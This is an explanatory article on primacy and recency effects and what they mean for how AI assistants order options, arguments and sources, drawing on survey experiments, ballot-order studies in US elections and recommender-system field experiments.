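# The order of options, arguments and sources in AI assistants' answers: primacy, recency and how to choose a sequence

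## What order effects are and where an assistant chooses an order

An order effect is a change in what people choose or believe caused only by the order in which they see or hear the same items. Researchers have looked for such effects in opinion surveys and on ballots for most of a century. The subject now also applies to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because many of their answers are lists and they have to choose which item to put first.

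Suppose someone asks an assistant for four phone plans that suit a person who travels a lot and uses little data at home. The assistant lists plans A, B, C and D, with a price and two lines of description for each. Someone else sends the same request and gets the same plans, prices and descriptions in the order D, C, B, A. If a few thousand people see the first answer, a few thousand similar people see the second, and more people sign up for A when it is at the top, the difference is an order effect. A single customer can't show this effect, because anyone who reads the second answer after the first has already seen the plans.

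Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, distinguish primacy effects, in which an item gains from being early in the list, from recency effects, in which it gains from being late. They add that many experiments found neither. One common explanation for primacy is satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer instead of comparing all of them.

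### Inclusion, emphasis and merit

Order is one of several things that can bias an answer. Whether an item is included at all usually matters more. If the assistant lists four plans and leaves out a fifth, the fifth gets no customers from that answer, whatever the order of the other four. Wording and emphasis also have their own effects. If only plan A is labeled "best value", it may sell well from any position.

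All of this can happen in ChatGPT's shopping results. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT does not necessarily show every available product, and it may leave clown costumes out of a list of dog costumes if the user has said they dislike clowns. It also generates labels such as "Budget-friendly", which does not necessarily mean the lowest price. When the user selects a product, ChatGPT may list the shops that sell it, ranked by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the maker or primary seller. The price in the initial answer typically comes from the first shop on that list and may not be the lowest, so the order of the shops can affect the price the user sees before they see the list.

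Whether an assistant includes an option also seems to vary less than where it places that option in a list. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, the same list of brands came back less than once in 100 runs, and the same list in the same order about once in 1,000. But some brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers to a given kind of request.

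Merit is harder to separate from order. Suppose A is the best plan for this traveller, and the assistant uses merit order, which runs from best to worst by a stated standard such as fit to the request. If most people choose A, that alone isn't evidence of an order effect, because they might have chosen it from third place too. The order effect is only the increase in how many people choose A because it is listed first, and measuring it requires also listing A in other positions.

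*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how easily the effect of an option's position can be confused with the effect of its quality. Participants answered questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and the correct answer was always option 1. They picked option 1 in 38.2% of cases, against 20.9% on other question sets where the order was random. The paper treats the gap as a positional bias. But people who know a little science would pick option 1 more than 25% of the time because it was always correct, so the 38.2% could reflect knowledge, position or both. The 20.9% is more informative because the order was random, and it is below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so participants had no general leaning towards the first option on those questions.

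An order effect is not always a mistake. A reader may pick the first suggestion because they assume the assistant put its best one on top. This is sensible if the assistant sorts by merit, but if the order came about by chance, it carries no information about quality. Both cases are order effects because the reader's choice depends on the sequence.

### Options, arguments and sources

Phone plans are options. The reader takes one and leaves the rest, so whatever A gains from its place some other plan loses.

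When an assistant lists arguments, an order effect is a shift in the reader's overall view rather than in which item they choose. Someone who asks for the pros and cons of leaving a job, for example, reads most of them and forms a view. In the experiment behind *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary either before or after a set of user reviews and then gave ratings. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position, though this breakdown was exploratory.

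An assistant also chooses an order for its sources, the links and citations it attaches to an answer. A reader may open a source, trust it without opening it, or ignore it, and researchers have to decide which of these to measure. Displays of sources also differ in much besides order. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of showing citations with an answer that had none, and only a sidebar increased readers' agreement with the claims. That is an effect of layout, and it doesn't show whether readers are more likely to open or trust the first link than the fourth.

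A single answer often contains options, arguments and sources. For example, it may list four plans, each with its advantages, drawbacks and a link or two. Moving a plan then also moves its arguments and links.

### What "first" means

The first item in a bulleted list is the top one, but order is less clear in prose. In the sentence "Plan B is cheaper, but most travellers would do better with plan D", B comes first and D is recommended. Swapping the two names would change the advice as well as the order, so an experiment on order in prose has to move whole passages without changing what they claim.

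A carousel, the row of picture cards common in shopping answers, starts at the left in English. Boise State University's *Ascending vs. descending order of response options*, a textbook chapter on survey design, describes a bias towards the left side of horizontal answer scales. The effect may not be the same size for product cards. A carousel also hides its later cards until the reader swipes, so people who never swipe don't see them.

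Even on paper, layout can make an option's place in the order unclear. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) studied voting in three Ohio counties. In one county, the names in a three-way race might run down the ballot, across it, or across two columns with the third name underneath. The second candidate could therefore be at the end of a row, and the researchers could not determine which layout each precinct had used.

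Someone listening to a list cannot glance back, and the last item is the freshest in memory when the list ends. Krosnick and Alwin therefore expected primacy in lists that people read and recency in lists that people hear. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on search by conversation, reports a possible bias towards both the first and the last results read aloud, and calls it an open problem. Listing the same four plans in order from A to D might thus favour A on a screen and D when read aloud.

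### Measuring an order effect

The usual way to measure an order effect is to reverse the order for half the people. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, gathered 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone polls in which a random half of the respondents heard the two possible answers in one order and the rest heard them in the other.

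The arithmetic is short. Take plans A and B only:

- Of the people who see A first, 54% choose A.
- Of the people who see A second, 48% choose A.
- The order effect is 54 − 48 = 6 percentage points.
- A's order-free share is (54 + 48) / 2 = 51%.

A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. A move from 25% to 28% is a rise of three percentage points but also a rise of 12%, so the unit matters. B's figures follow from A's. B gets 52% when it comes first and 46% when it comes second, which is also a gap of six points. The 51% is the share A would get if half of all readers saw each version. Calling it "order-free" is slightly inaccurate, since everybody saw the plans in some order.

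People have to be randomly assigned to the two versions, and there have to be enough of them. With 100 people in each group, a gap of six points or more would appear by chance about four times in ten, compared with less than once in a hundred with 1,000 in each group.

In Krosnick and Alwin's data from the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, respondents read a card with 13 qualities and named the three most desirable in a child. The analysis covered 905 people who had the standard card and 446 who had the same card in reverse order. "Is honest" was third on the standard card, where 65.7% picked it, and third from the bottom on the reversed one, where 48.4% did, a gap of 17.3 points. But the assignment was not purely random. The people with the standard card were better educated, and Krosnick and Alwin think this made the order effect look smaller than it was. Because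 the groups were also unequal in size, pooling everybody puts honesty at 60%, while averaging the two orders, as in the phone-plan sum, gives 57%.

Reversing a list also cannot show how position affects the middle item, because the seventh of 13 items is still seventh when the list is reversed. Rotation avoids this by moving each item through every position. Four plans would appear as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, with each plan in each position equally often. The Ohio counties that Miller and Krosnick studied rotated candidates' names in this way from precinct to precinct. The two researchers point out that without some such variation, a good result for the top name is little evidence that its position helped. If every ballot is alphabetical, the top candidate also has a name from early in the alphabet, and voters may like such names for reasons unrelated to position.

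### Why published effect sizes do not line up

Studies of order effects often use the same name for different quantities. Miller and Krosnick subtract a candidate's share when listed last from the share when listed first, and find an average advantage of 2.5 points for being first. Holbrook and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their positive average of 2.19 means that the option people heard last did better.

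Other researchers compare the first place with something other than the last. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, compare it with an equal share of the vote, which is 25% in a race of four. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, compare it with the average of all the other places. Koppell and Steen's figures for the New York City vote in the 1998 Democratic primary for governor allow each comparison. Precincts rotated the names, and the four places on the ballot, from first to last, drew 27.3%, 24.0%, 23.5% and 25.3% of the vote.

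| Comparison | Used by | Advantage of first place |
|---|---|---|
| First against last | Miller and Krosnick | 27.3 − 25.3 = 2.0 points |
| First against an equal share | Koppell and Steen | 27.3 − 25.0 = 2.3 points |
| First against the average of the other places | Ho and Imai | 27.3 − 24.3 = 3.0 points |

Every row uses the same votes, but the largest figure is 1.5 times the smallest. For pooled shares like these, the last two rows can be converted into each other. With n positions, the gap between the first position and the average of the others is n/(n − 1) times the gap between the first position and an equal share, apart from rounding, so it is twice as large in a two-candidate race. The gap between first and last can't be converted this way because it depends on the last position's share, which here was higher than that of either middle position.

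The choice of comparison can matter far more than this. For George W. Bush in California in 2000, Ho and Imai estimate an effect of about nine points when they compare first place with last, and about one point when they compare first place with all the others. Part of the nine-point difference arose because Bush happened to be listed first in districts with more registered Republicans, since California draws the order by lottery once and then rotates it through its districts. Comparing first place with all the others uses every district, so a few unusual ones affect the result less.

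Order can also change a candidate's chance of winning, which is measured separately from vote share. In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2012) studied 7,846 local elections in California and found that first-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order made no difference. The 4.8-point gap is a difference in how often candidates won. In the phone-plan example, if A and B were candidates and every voter saw the same order, A would win 54 to 46 when listed first and lose 48 to 52 when listed second, so a six-point shift in vote share would change the winner. If A had 70% support, A would win despite a shift of that size.

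### Why an answer always has an order

The language models behind these assistants write a list from the beginning. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, usually with some randomness, and repeats the process with the longer text. *OrderGPT* (2026) describes this fixed sequence, typically left to right, as the convention for such models. After writing "1.", the model has to name a plan. If plan B has a 40% chance of being named and plan D 35%, B comes first in about four answers out of ten, even if no one decided that it should. The second item then depends partly on the first.

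A model can plan ahead as it writes. Anthropic found that its model Claude comes up with possible rhymes in advance when it writes poetry, then writes the line to reach them. It may do something similar with a list of plans, though the poems do not establish that. The order of a model's input can also skew its answer, because models can have a position bias, a tendency to favour items by where they appear. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent chose the first option it saw in 56.3% of 14,976 trials.

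One of the four plans will come first even if developers don't choose an order. To choose one, they can use merit order or a fixed convention, which is a rule such as alphabetical order that ignores merit and is the same for everyone. They can also use randomisation, which makes each item equally likely to hold each place. With any of these, they can add disclosure, which means telling the reader how the items were ordered.

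## Why people favour the first or the last item

Someone who signs up for plan A because it is at the top of the list may have stopped reading there, or may have read all four plans and assumed the assistant was recommending the first. A developer could correct that assumption with a note that the order is alphabetical, but the note wouldn't do much for someone who never looked at plans B, C and D.

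### Satisficing on the page and by ear

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people satisfice to save effort. Survey researchers apply his idea to how people answer questions. A careful answer takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, combining it into a judgment, and matching that judgment to one of the answers offered. According to Holbrook and colleagues, people who satisfice still take all four steps, but they look mainly for reasons in favour of an option and tend to stop once they find an acceptable one.

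Two habits favour the first options in a printed list: people look for reasons to accept an option, and they stop when one seems good enough. A traveller comparing phone plans A to D may think of cheap calls from abroad as a reason to choose A, and read no further. Krosnick and Alwin give two reasons why A has an advantage even if the traveller reads on. The traveller judges the other plans against A, and has less attention left for D because of thinking about the earlier plans.

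Suppose each plan has a 50% chance of seeming good enough, and every reader takes the first one that does. A gets 50% of readers, B gets 25%, C gets 12.5% and D gets about 6%, while the last 6% find nothing they like. If each plan has only a 20% chance of seeming good enough, A gets 20% and D about 10%, so the gap between them shrinks from 44 points to 10. Satisficing therefore favours early options most when many of the options are acceptable. None of the experiments below found a drop as steep as in the 50% case, presumably because many people compare at least some of the options.

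When an assistant reads out plans A to D, the listener can't dwell on A, B or C because the next plan follows immediately. The assistant stops only after D, so the listener thinks longest about D and is more likely to find reasons in its favour. D is also the freshest in memory. On the page, the same habits favour the first plan. If the spoken list is long, A may also benefit, since early items are the most likely to enter long-term memory.

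Satisficing should also be more common when the task is hard, when people have less skill at such tasks, and when they care less about the answer. Researchers can test these predictions without observing people's thought processes directly.

### Thirteen qualities on a card

The 1984 General Social Survey experiment, in which people chose the three most desirable of 13 qualities in a child, tested the part of the theory about reading. Other qualities besides honesty also gained from an early place. "Has good manners" got 26.4% when it was first on the card and 10.1% when it was last. "Is a good student" got 16.4% when first and 6.5% when last. Both shares were about two and a half times as large in first place as in last.

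Qualities near the middle of the card changed much less, as expected, because reversing the card hardly moves them. Five of the seven middle qualities changed by 2.2 points or less. Obedience gained six points when it moved up from ninth to fifth. Getting along with other children lost almost four points when it moved up from eighth to sixth. A primacy effect would have produced a gain, but the loss could be chance.

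Order did not overturn strong preferences. Honesty was the most popular quality on both cards, and good judgment was the second most popular. But good manners fell from fifth to eleventh in popularity when the card was reversed.

The same people then named the three least important qualities, and here order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this was because the list was by then three items shorter and already familiar. People may also have had firmer views about what didn't matter. With either card, about 75% put acting like a boy or like a girl among the least important.

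The researchers then compared two groups. People in the first had no education beyond high school and scored six or less out of ten on a vocabulary test, while those in the second had at least some college and scored seven or more. All six qualities at the two ends of the card shifted significantly in the first group, but only one did in the second. The different group sizes explain part of this contrast, but the shifts were also substantially larger in the first group for four of the six qualities. Satisficing would produce this pattern if comparing 13 items takes more effort for people with less practice. The evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded how far down the card each person read.

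### Two options over the telephone

The claim about listening has been tested on a much larger scale. Holbrook and colleagues analysed the 548 Gallup experiments from 149 telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000, with an average of 853 people in each experiment. The option people heard last gained significantly in 19.2% of the experiments. The option they heard first gained significantly in 1.8%, which is no more than chance would produce if order had no effect. The average shift across all the experiments was 2.19 points towards the last option.

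The other 79% of the experiments showed no significant effect, but order may still have had an influence in them. With about 427 people hearing each version and opinion evenly split, a gap has to reach nearly seven percentage points to count as significant. A real effect of two or three points would usually go undetected in a single experiment.

Wording made a large difference to the recency effect. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 1 by averaging measures of its number of sentences, sentence length and word length. Each 0.1 increase in difficulty added about 1.8 points to the effect. Full-sentence answers added 1.9 points compared with one-word answers. The effect was somewhat weaker when the two answers were simple opposites, such as "friendly" and "not friendly", although this result was only marginally significant.

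Each earlier question in the interview added about 0.03 points, so 50 of them would add 1.5. This trend seems limited to long interviews, because the researchers did not find it among experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions.

Recency also depended on how a question began. Some questions had an opening, such as "Which of the following", that signalled respondents should wait for the options. Others started with what sounded like a complete question, such as how the respondent felt about President Clinton, and only then asked whether he was trustworthy or dangerous. The recency effect was 1.5 points smaller for the second kind, which left almost none. Respondents may have formed their own view during the pause and then accepted the first option that matched it. Questions that went straight to the options ("Do you think he is trustworthy or dangerous?") did not differ significantly from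 the first kind.

Education changed nearly all of this:

| Education | Average recency effect | Added by moving from 0 to 1 on the difficulty scale | Change when the question first sounds complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 2.9 points | 28 points | −4.5 points |
| Finished high school | 2.6 points | 21 points | −2.7 points |
| At least some college | 0.6 points | 1 point (not significant) | about 0 |

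The 28 points in the table are an extrapolation, because a question would have to be extreme in all three respects to span the whole scale. But the pattern fits satisficing well, since hard wording increased the order effect among people who would find it hard and changed it little among others.

The findings on age fit the theory less well. The researchers expected a larger effect among people over 65, whose working memory tends to be weaker, but it was 2.1 points for them and 2.2 for younger people. Difficult wording did increase recency more among older respondents, so age may matter only when the question is demanding. Together, the measured features of the questions explained only 17% of the variation between experiments.

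The evidence for the account of pauses is also weak. In recordings of 71 interviews, interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after an opening that sounded complete and 0.32 seconds between the options of a question that ran straight on. The comparison involved only one question of each kind, and the difference was only marginally significant. A small average effect also doesn't show that respondents thought harder. Some may favour the first option and others the last, so that their preferences cancel out in the average, and Holbrook and colleagues could not exclude this possibility.

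### Quality signals, fatigue and memory

People may favour the first item for reasons other than satisficing. They may treat position as a sign of quality, because many lists do put the best item first. They may also tire, so that each item takes more effort to consider than the one before. Or they may read everything and then go back to the items they remember, which are often the first and the last.

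These explanations lead to different predictions about the bottom of a list. If readers expect quality to fall from top to bottom, or tire as they go, interest should decline all the way down, and the last item should do no better than the one above it. If memory is responsible, the last item should do better.

Novarese and Wilson (2013), in *Being in the Right Place*, tested the effect of list position using emails that tell economists about new papers. An algorithm sorts the papers by expected popularity, and volunteer editors often adjust the order. The researchers shuffled about a third of the lists without telling subscribers, who could download as many papers as they liked. The first paper got 44% more downloads than an average paper in the lists that kept their usual order, and 28% more in the shuffled lists. Some of the first paper's usual advantage therefore came from merit, but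 most of it remained when the order was random.

*Being in the Right Place* (Harris, Novarese and Wilson, 2018), a revised analysis, used 530 of the lists and about 35,000 downloads. In the shuffled lists, the first paper got 42% more downloads than average. The last got 23% more than average, and clearly more than the paper just above it. Neither a quality signal nor simple fatigue can produce that rise at the end of the list.

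This rules them out as complete explanations, but they could still be partly right. A belief that the best paper comes first could account for much of the gain at the top, while something else explains the gain at the bottom. Subscribers had good reason to hold that belief, because they had received sorted lists for years and didn't know about the shuffling.

Novarese and Wilson also found that the first-place effect disappeared in shuffled lists of four to eleven papers but persisted in longer lists, where the last paper gained as well. This contrast suggests that length matters, but the researchers did not assign lengths at random, and a different cutoff between short and long lists left a marginal effect in the short ones. The 2018 version of the paper gives the contrast less weight.

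The download times count against the idea that papers at both ends gain because some readers work down the list and others work up. When someone downloaded at least three papers from a list, they went strictly from top to bottom in 67% of cases, strictly from bottom to top in at most 6%, and back and forth in the rest. Harris and colleagues also estimated a separate pattern for each user, and for 72% of users, interest declined down the list and then rose at the last paper. They conclude that the two ends are easier to notice or return to. Readers could produce this pattern by going down the list and then partway back up, or by remembering the ends best. We can't tell which from this experiment, because it recorded downloads and not what people remembered.

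### Views, downloads and citations

Every Monday, the US National Bureau of Economic Research sent more than 23,000 subscribers a list of about 20 new papers. The papers were ordered by serial number, which depended on when staff finished routine checks. The order was not randomised, but in *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found no link between a paper's place and signs of its quality, such as a highly cited author.

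The first paper received about 39% more views, 34% more downloads and 31% more citations. Reading the logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages gives lower figures of 33%, 29% and 27%. The last paper also gained views and downloads, but showed no clear increase in citations.

The extra citations are the most surprising result, because citing a paper takes far more thought than clicking on it. But more economists had seen the first paper, and people can only cite what they know about, so the citations don't show that economists judged it to be better.

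The advantage of being listed first doesn't seem to depend on an editor who sorts by merit. The NBER list was not ranked, while the other emails usually were, yet the first paper's gain in downloads was about as large as in the shuffled lists. Some subscribers may still have assumed that the best paper came first.

Satisficing and fatigue would both produce a gradual decline, and views and downloads did fall by about 1% with each step down the list. But the extra gain for first place was far larger than that, and second place had no clear bonus. Feenberg and colleagues think skimming fits best, with busy people looking at a few prominent places before something interrupts them. The first paper's gain in downloads was about 12% in July and August, when academics may be less busy, compared with 38% in the rest of the year. The summer figure covers only 17 weeks, so the difference could be noise.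 The second paper also did worse when a well-known author had the first, which hints at satisficing, but this happened in just five weeks.

Subscribers with university addresses showed nearly the same first-place effect as everyone else, whereas in the telephone polls a college education removed most of the order effect. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because one is a percentage of downloads and the other a shift in percentage points. But economists are quite capable of comparing 20 titles, so if they favour the first one, lack of time or interest is a more likely reason than lack of skill.

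### Hotels and recommendations

The first item in a recommendation list often gains clicks from its position. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) covers ten million recommendations of related articles in two research tools, which shuffled some of the lists at random. The first item drew 53% more clicks than expected in one tool and 87% more in the other. Click rates were very low, however, and the 87% increase was a rise from 0.68% to 1.28% of recommendations.

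A more recent field experiment, *The Impact of Position and Contrast Effects in Recommender Systems* (2025), found instead that a relevant product drew more clicks in second or third place in a list than in first. Making the other products irrelevant also raised clicks on the relevant one, but lowered clicks on the list as a whole. Simple satisficing doesn't explain why second or third place did best, since a reader who finds a suitable product at the top should stop there. The researchers think people click on what stands out, and a product may stand out more when people have something before it to compare it with.

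Hotel booking shows a third pattern. In one experiment, 858 people in Israel chose among ten four-star Tel Aviv hotels with similar prices and review scores, on a page that imitated a booking site. Each hotel appeared once in each place across ten versions of the page. If order made no difference, every place would have got 10% of the choices. The first three places got about 13% each, the fifth and sixth got 6% and 6.6%, and the share rose again towards the bottom. When asked what had influenced them, people mentioned photos, prices and reviews, but nobody mentioned position.

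In the experiment, order may have affected people's choices mainly by influencing which hotels they examined, rather than how they judged them afterwards. People could open a hotel's page for more detail, and on average they opened between three and four. They were less likely to open hotels in the middle of the list. A hotel they opened had a 21% chance of being chosen, against 3.5% for one they didn't, though part of that gap must exist because people open the hotels they already like.

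A statistical model of the hotel choices suggested that 58% of people leaned towards the top of the list and 42% towards the bottom. That would support the idea that there are two kinds of reader, which the email data are evidence against. But the model assumed that each person's preference either rose or fell steadily along the list, so it could not represent someone who favours both ends. People also spent no real money, and they might look more closely at hotels for an actual trip.

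### When to expect a large, small or reversed effect

Different explanations can hold for different people, or for one person on different days. It helps to separate them because each implies different conditions for an order effect. Some entries in this table are inferred from the explanation and have not been tested directly.

| Explanation | Larger effect | Small or no effect | Last item gains |
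|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Many acceptable options, hard wording, little time or interest | One option is clearly best, or the reader cares enough to compare them all | People hear the options and cannot look back |
| Position as a sign of quality | Readers trust the list to be in merit order and can't judge the items themselves | Readers know that the order is alphabetical or random | Readers expect the best item at the end, as in a countdown |
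| Fatigue | A long list in which each item takes effort | A short list, or items that are quick to judge | Readers start at the bottom |
| Memory | A long list that is no longer in view | A short list that stays on the screen | People choose immediately after hearing the list |

Most of these conditions suggest a modest primacy effect for the four phone plans on a screen. The list is short and stays in view, so fatigue and memory should matter little. Satisficing could matter more if all four plans are acceptable, and so could the reader's belief that the assistant has put the best plan first.

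The effect of order is harder to predict for spoken answers, because the evidence for primacy in reading and recency in listening comes mostly from separate experiments that differ in other ways, such as the number of options. A direct test would randomly assign people to read or hear the same options and reverse the order for half of each group.

A telephone pollster who reads out two answers isn't recommending either, so respondents have little reason to think the first is better. But someone who asks a voice assistant for phone plans may well expect to hear the best one first. Satisficing would then favour plan D, the last one they hear, while the apparent recommendation would favour plan A. The listener can also interrupt after plan A and accept it, whereas nobody in the Gallup recordings interrupted before hearing all the answers.

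## How much the first place on a ballot is worth

Elections have produced some of the best evidence on order effects because voters make real choices, officials count every vote, and some places vary the order of the names by lottery or rotation. First place often adds one to three percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. The gain can be close to zero for well-known candidates with a party label, and close to ten points in obscure contests between members of the same party.

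### How officials vary the order

Before each election, California officials put the 26 letters into identical capsules, shake them in a container and draw them one by one. They use the resulting order instead of the alphabet to list candidates, so Campbell comes before Carlson if M was drawn before R. For statewide offices, they then rotate the list through 80 districts. In local contests every voter gets the same order, so researchers have to compare many contests instead of districts within one contest.

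The draw takes place after candidates have entered, so they can't pick a contest knowing they will be listed first. Ho and Imai also checked 23 of the drawn alphabets and found no sign that they weren't random.

New York City rotates candidates' names on a much finer scale. Koppell and Steen had results from 5,616 precincts, with an average of about 81 votes each. With precincts that small, every order appears in each neighbourhood, so local political leanings can't do much to favour one ballot position.

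Many other places don't vary the order. Florida, for example, gives the top place to the party that won the last governor's race (Soule, 2026, *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?*). A good result for the first candidate listed there may only reflect the party's popularity.

Even the best vote counts leave one gap. Ballots are secret, so nobody knows which voters followed the order or why.

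### The main estimates

Three more studies add to the evidence from Ohio, New York City and California. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) examines a state that rotates the order of names across 323 towns and city wards. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analyses 29,076 local elections in California. *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge* (Grant, 2017) covers the 2014 primaries in Texas, where officials also draw the order of candidates by lot.

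| Study | Elections | Gain from first place |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and Krosnick | Ohio general election, 1992 | About 2.5 points, counting only races with a significant effect |
| Koppell and Steen | New York City Democratic primaries, 1998 | About 2 points for statewide offices, median of 3.6 for local ones |
| Ho and Imai | California statewide general elections, 1978–2002 | About 0 for Democrats and Republicans, 0.2 to 0.6 points for minor parties |
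| Ho and Imai | California statewide primaries, 1978–2002 | About 2 points for Democrats and Republicans |
| Grant | Texas primaries, 2014 | Average of 5.3 points, nearly 10 in low-profile contests |
| MacInnis and colleagues | New Hampshire primaries, 2000–2004 | 2.8 points, counting only significant effects |
| MacInnis and colleagues | New Hampshire general elections, 2012 and 2016 | 1.1 points, counting only significant or nearly significant effects |
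| Freeder and colleagues | California local elections, 1995–2021 | 1.3 to 1.5 points |

These studies don't all compare first place with the same thing, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Averages that leave out statistically insignificant results tend to be too high, because an estimate has to be fairly large to count as significant. In Ohio, 48% of the 118 races had significant results.

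The New Hampshire study is best known for finding primacy in 86% of 84 tests. That percentage counts every difference in favour of first place, however small, and chance alone would produce about 50%. It also doesn't match the paper's breakdown, which gives 90% of 51 tests in primaries and 67% of 33 in general elections, or 81% overall. Only about 24 of the 84 tests (29%) showed a statistically significant gain. The tests also overlap, since in a two-way race one candidate's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. The results lean towards first place, but they don't show that order mattered in 86% of contests.

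New York's results are similar. First place drew more than an equal share of the vote in 71 of 79 contests, but only 17 of the gains in the 75 local contests were significant, even at a lenient threshold. Local results ranged from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 11.4. Pooling them gives a steadier estimate. First places drew 47.9% of the local votes, compared with the 45.4% expected if order made no difference.

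Comparing first-placed candidates with all the others can inflate the effect of ballot order when races differ in size. In the California local elections, candidates in first place averaged 33% of the vote and the others averaged 22.9%, but most of that ten-point gap comes from differences in the number of candidates per race. If every candidate got an equal share in a race of two and a race of ten, the two first-placed candidates would average 30% and the other ten would average 14%, because nine of those ten come from the larger race. When Freeder and colleagues compared only races with the same number of candidates, the gap shrank to about 1.5 points.

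### When a small gain changes the winner

In seven of New York's 79 contests, the gain from first place was larger than the winner's margin. One was a US House primary among Anthony Weiner, Melinda Katz and two others. Katz beat Weiner by 3,575 votes to 3,282 on ballots that listed her first, and Weiner beat Katz by 3,729 to 3,110 on ballots that listed him first. Weiner won overall by fewer than 500 votes out of 45,113, and Koppell and Steen think Katz would probably have won if she had been first on every ballot. Their research began as support for an unsuccessful lawsuit by Koppell's father against New York State's practice of giving one candidate the top place throughout a contest.

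In the California local elections that Meredith and Salant studied, candidates listed first won about one in ten of the contests they would otherwise have lost. The advantage grew with the number of candidates. If order had no effect, the first candidate would have won 50% of the time both in races between two people for one seat and in races with six people for three seats, but the actual rates were 53.1% and 61%. Candidates in the middle of the list bore most of the loss, and were 2.5 percentage points less likely to win than they would have been without an order effect.

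These contests also allow a test of satisficing. A voter with three votes who takes the first three acceptable names always has a vote left for the second name, so the second candidate should do as well as the first. But the second was about seven percentage points less likely to win. So satisficing with a fixed standard can't be the whole explanation, at least if voters know how many votes they have.

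### Do prominent candidates gain anything?

Ho and Imai's result for major parties is the main evidence that ballot order can have little or no effect. Across California's statewide general elections, being listed first raised the Democrats' share by an average of 0.05 percentage points and lowered the Republicans' by 0.06. The margins of error allow for a gain of up to about one point, but not two or three. Minor-party candidates gained less than a point, which was still large for candidates who often had under 1% of the vote.

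Krosnick and colleagues dispute this null result. In a 2014 reanalysis, summarised by MacInnis and colleagues, they found that more than 93% of 402 candidates in California general elections did better when listed first. Krosnick's group also says that Ho and Imai's data contained entry errors and that the analysis should have adjusted for each district's party registration. Ho and Imai instead averaged over many elections and candidates, so that chance imbalances between districts would tend to cancel out. The two positions are closer than they look, because the 93% figure gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and a gain of half a point would fit both sets of results.

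An earlier paper by Krosnick and two colleagues estimated that being listed first gained George W. Bush nine or ten points in California in 2000. The 2014 reanalysis puts the gain at 1.7 points, which was only marginally significant. The older figure still appears in a guide for election officials by the Center for Civic Design (2025) and in an explainer that the MIT Election Lab updated in October 2026.

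The strongest evidence for an effect in a famous race comes from New Hampshire in 2016. Donald Trump gained 1.7 points from being listed first and Hillary Clinton gained 1.5, though both estimates were near the threshold for statistical significance. Most voters probably knew a lot about both candidates, but MacInnis and colleagues suggest that many disliked both and couldn't decide, so the order of names could have swayed them. They also calculate that Clinton would have become president if Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida had rotated the names on their ballots, but this assumes that a shaky estimate from one small state holds in three others.

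Other evidence on major parties is mixed. The MIT Election Lab describes a 2024 study of Wyoming in which Grant found that listing the prevailing party first raised its candidates' share by two points or more. It also describes work on California's 1998 general election by Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen, who found that some candidates lost votes by being listed first and that last place helped as often as first.

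Party labels probably explain much of the difference between these small or uncertain gains and the larger ones in primaries. A voter who always chooses Democrats can find the Democrat anywhere on a general-election ballot, but the label doesn't help in a primary where every candidate is a Democrat. The gain also tends to be larger when voters know less about the candidates. In New York it was about two points for statewide offices and almost four for local party posts. In California's local elections it was largest for offices such as treasurer and clerk, and not statistically significant for mayor. In New Hampshire it was 2.4 points smaller in the most publicised contests than in the least publicised, and 1.1 points smaller when the current officeholder was running. The publicity difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the other conditions.

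First place was not clearly worth more when school board elections coincided with a presidential race, although that would be expected because people who turn out to vote for president may know little about the school board. Meredith and Salant found no clear difference. Freeder and colleagues estimated that first place was worth 1.5 points in elections held alongside presidential ones and 1.1 points in elections held separately, a gap that could be due to chance.

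### Yes-or-no questions and rankings

Order seems to have little or no effect on ballot propositions, the proposed laws that voters accept or reject one at a time. In California, approval falls by about half a point with each step down the list. But this may not be due to order, because state law long put proposals from the legislature, 72% of which passed, above those from citizens, 37% of which passed. Matsusaka (2016), in *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections*, avoided this problem by studying 240 propositions in Texas, which draws their order by lottery, and by comparing the results of 242 Californian propositions with earlier opinion polls on the same questions.

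Neither method showed a reliable advantage for the top of the list. In Texas the correlation between place and approval was −0.01. When Matsusaka compared only propositions on the same ballot, later ones did slightly better, and the margin of error allowed for a loss of at most about one point from being listed ten places lower. An earlier study in San Diego found that approval fell by 0.12 points for each extra contest listed before the propositions, but those contests moved the whole block of propositions down the ballot without changing their order.

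Texas has a large order effect for candidates in primaries and no detectable one for propositions. The electorates differ, since propositions usually come up in quiet odd-numbered years, and the tasks differ too. A voter who picks the first acceptable candidate rejects the remaining candidates without reading their names, whereas a voter who accepts the first proposition still has the second to consider and can leave it blank if tired. Matsusaka points out that fatigue gives voters no obvious reason to vote no.

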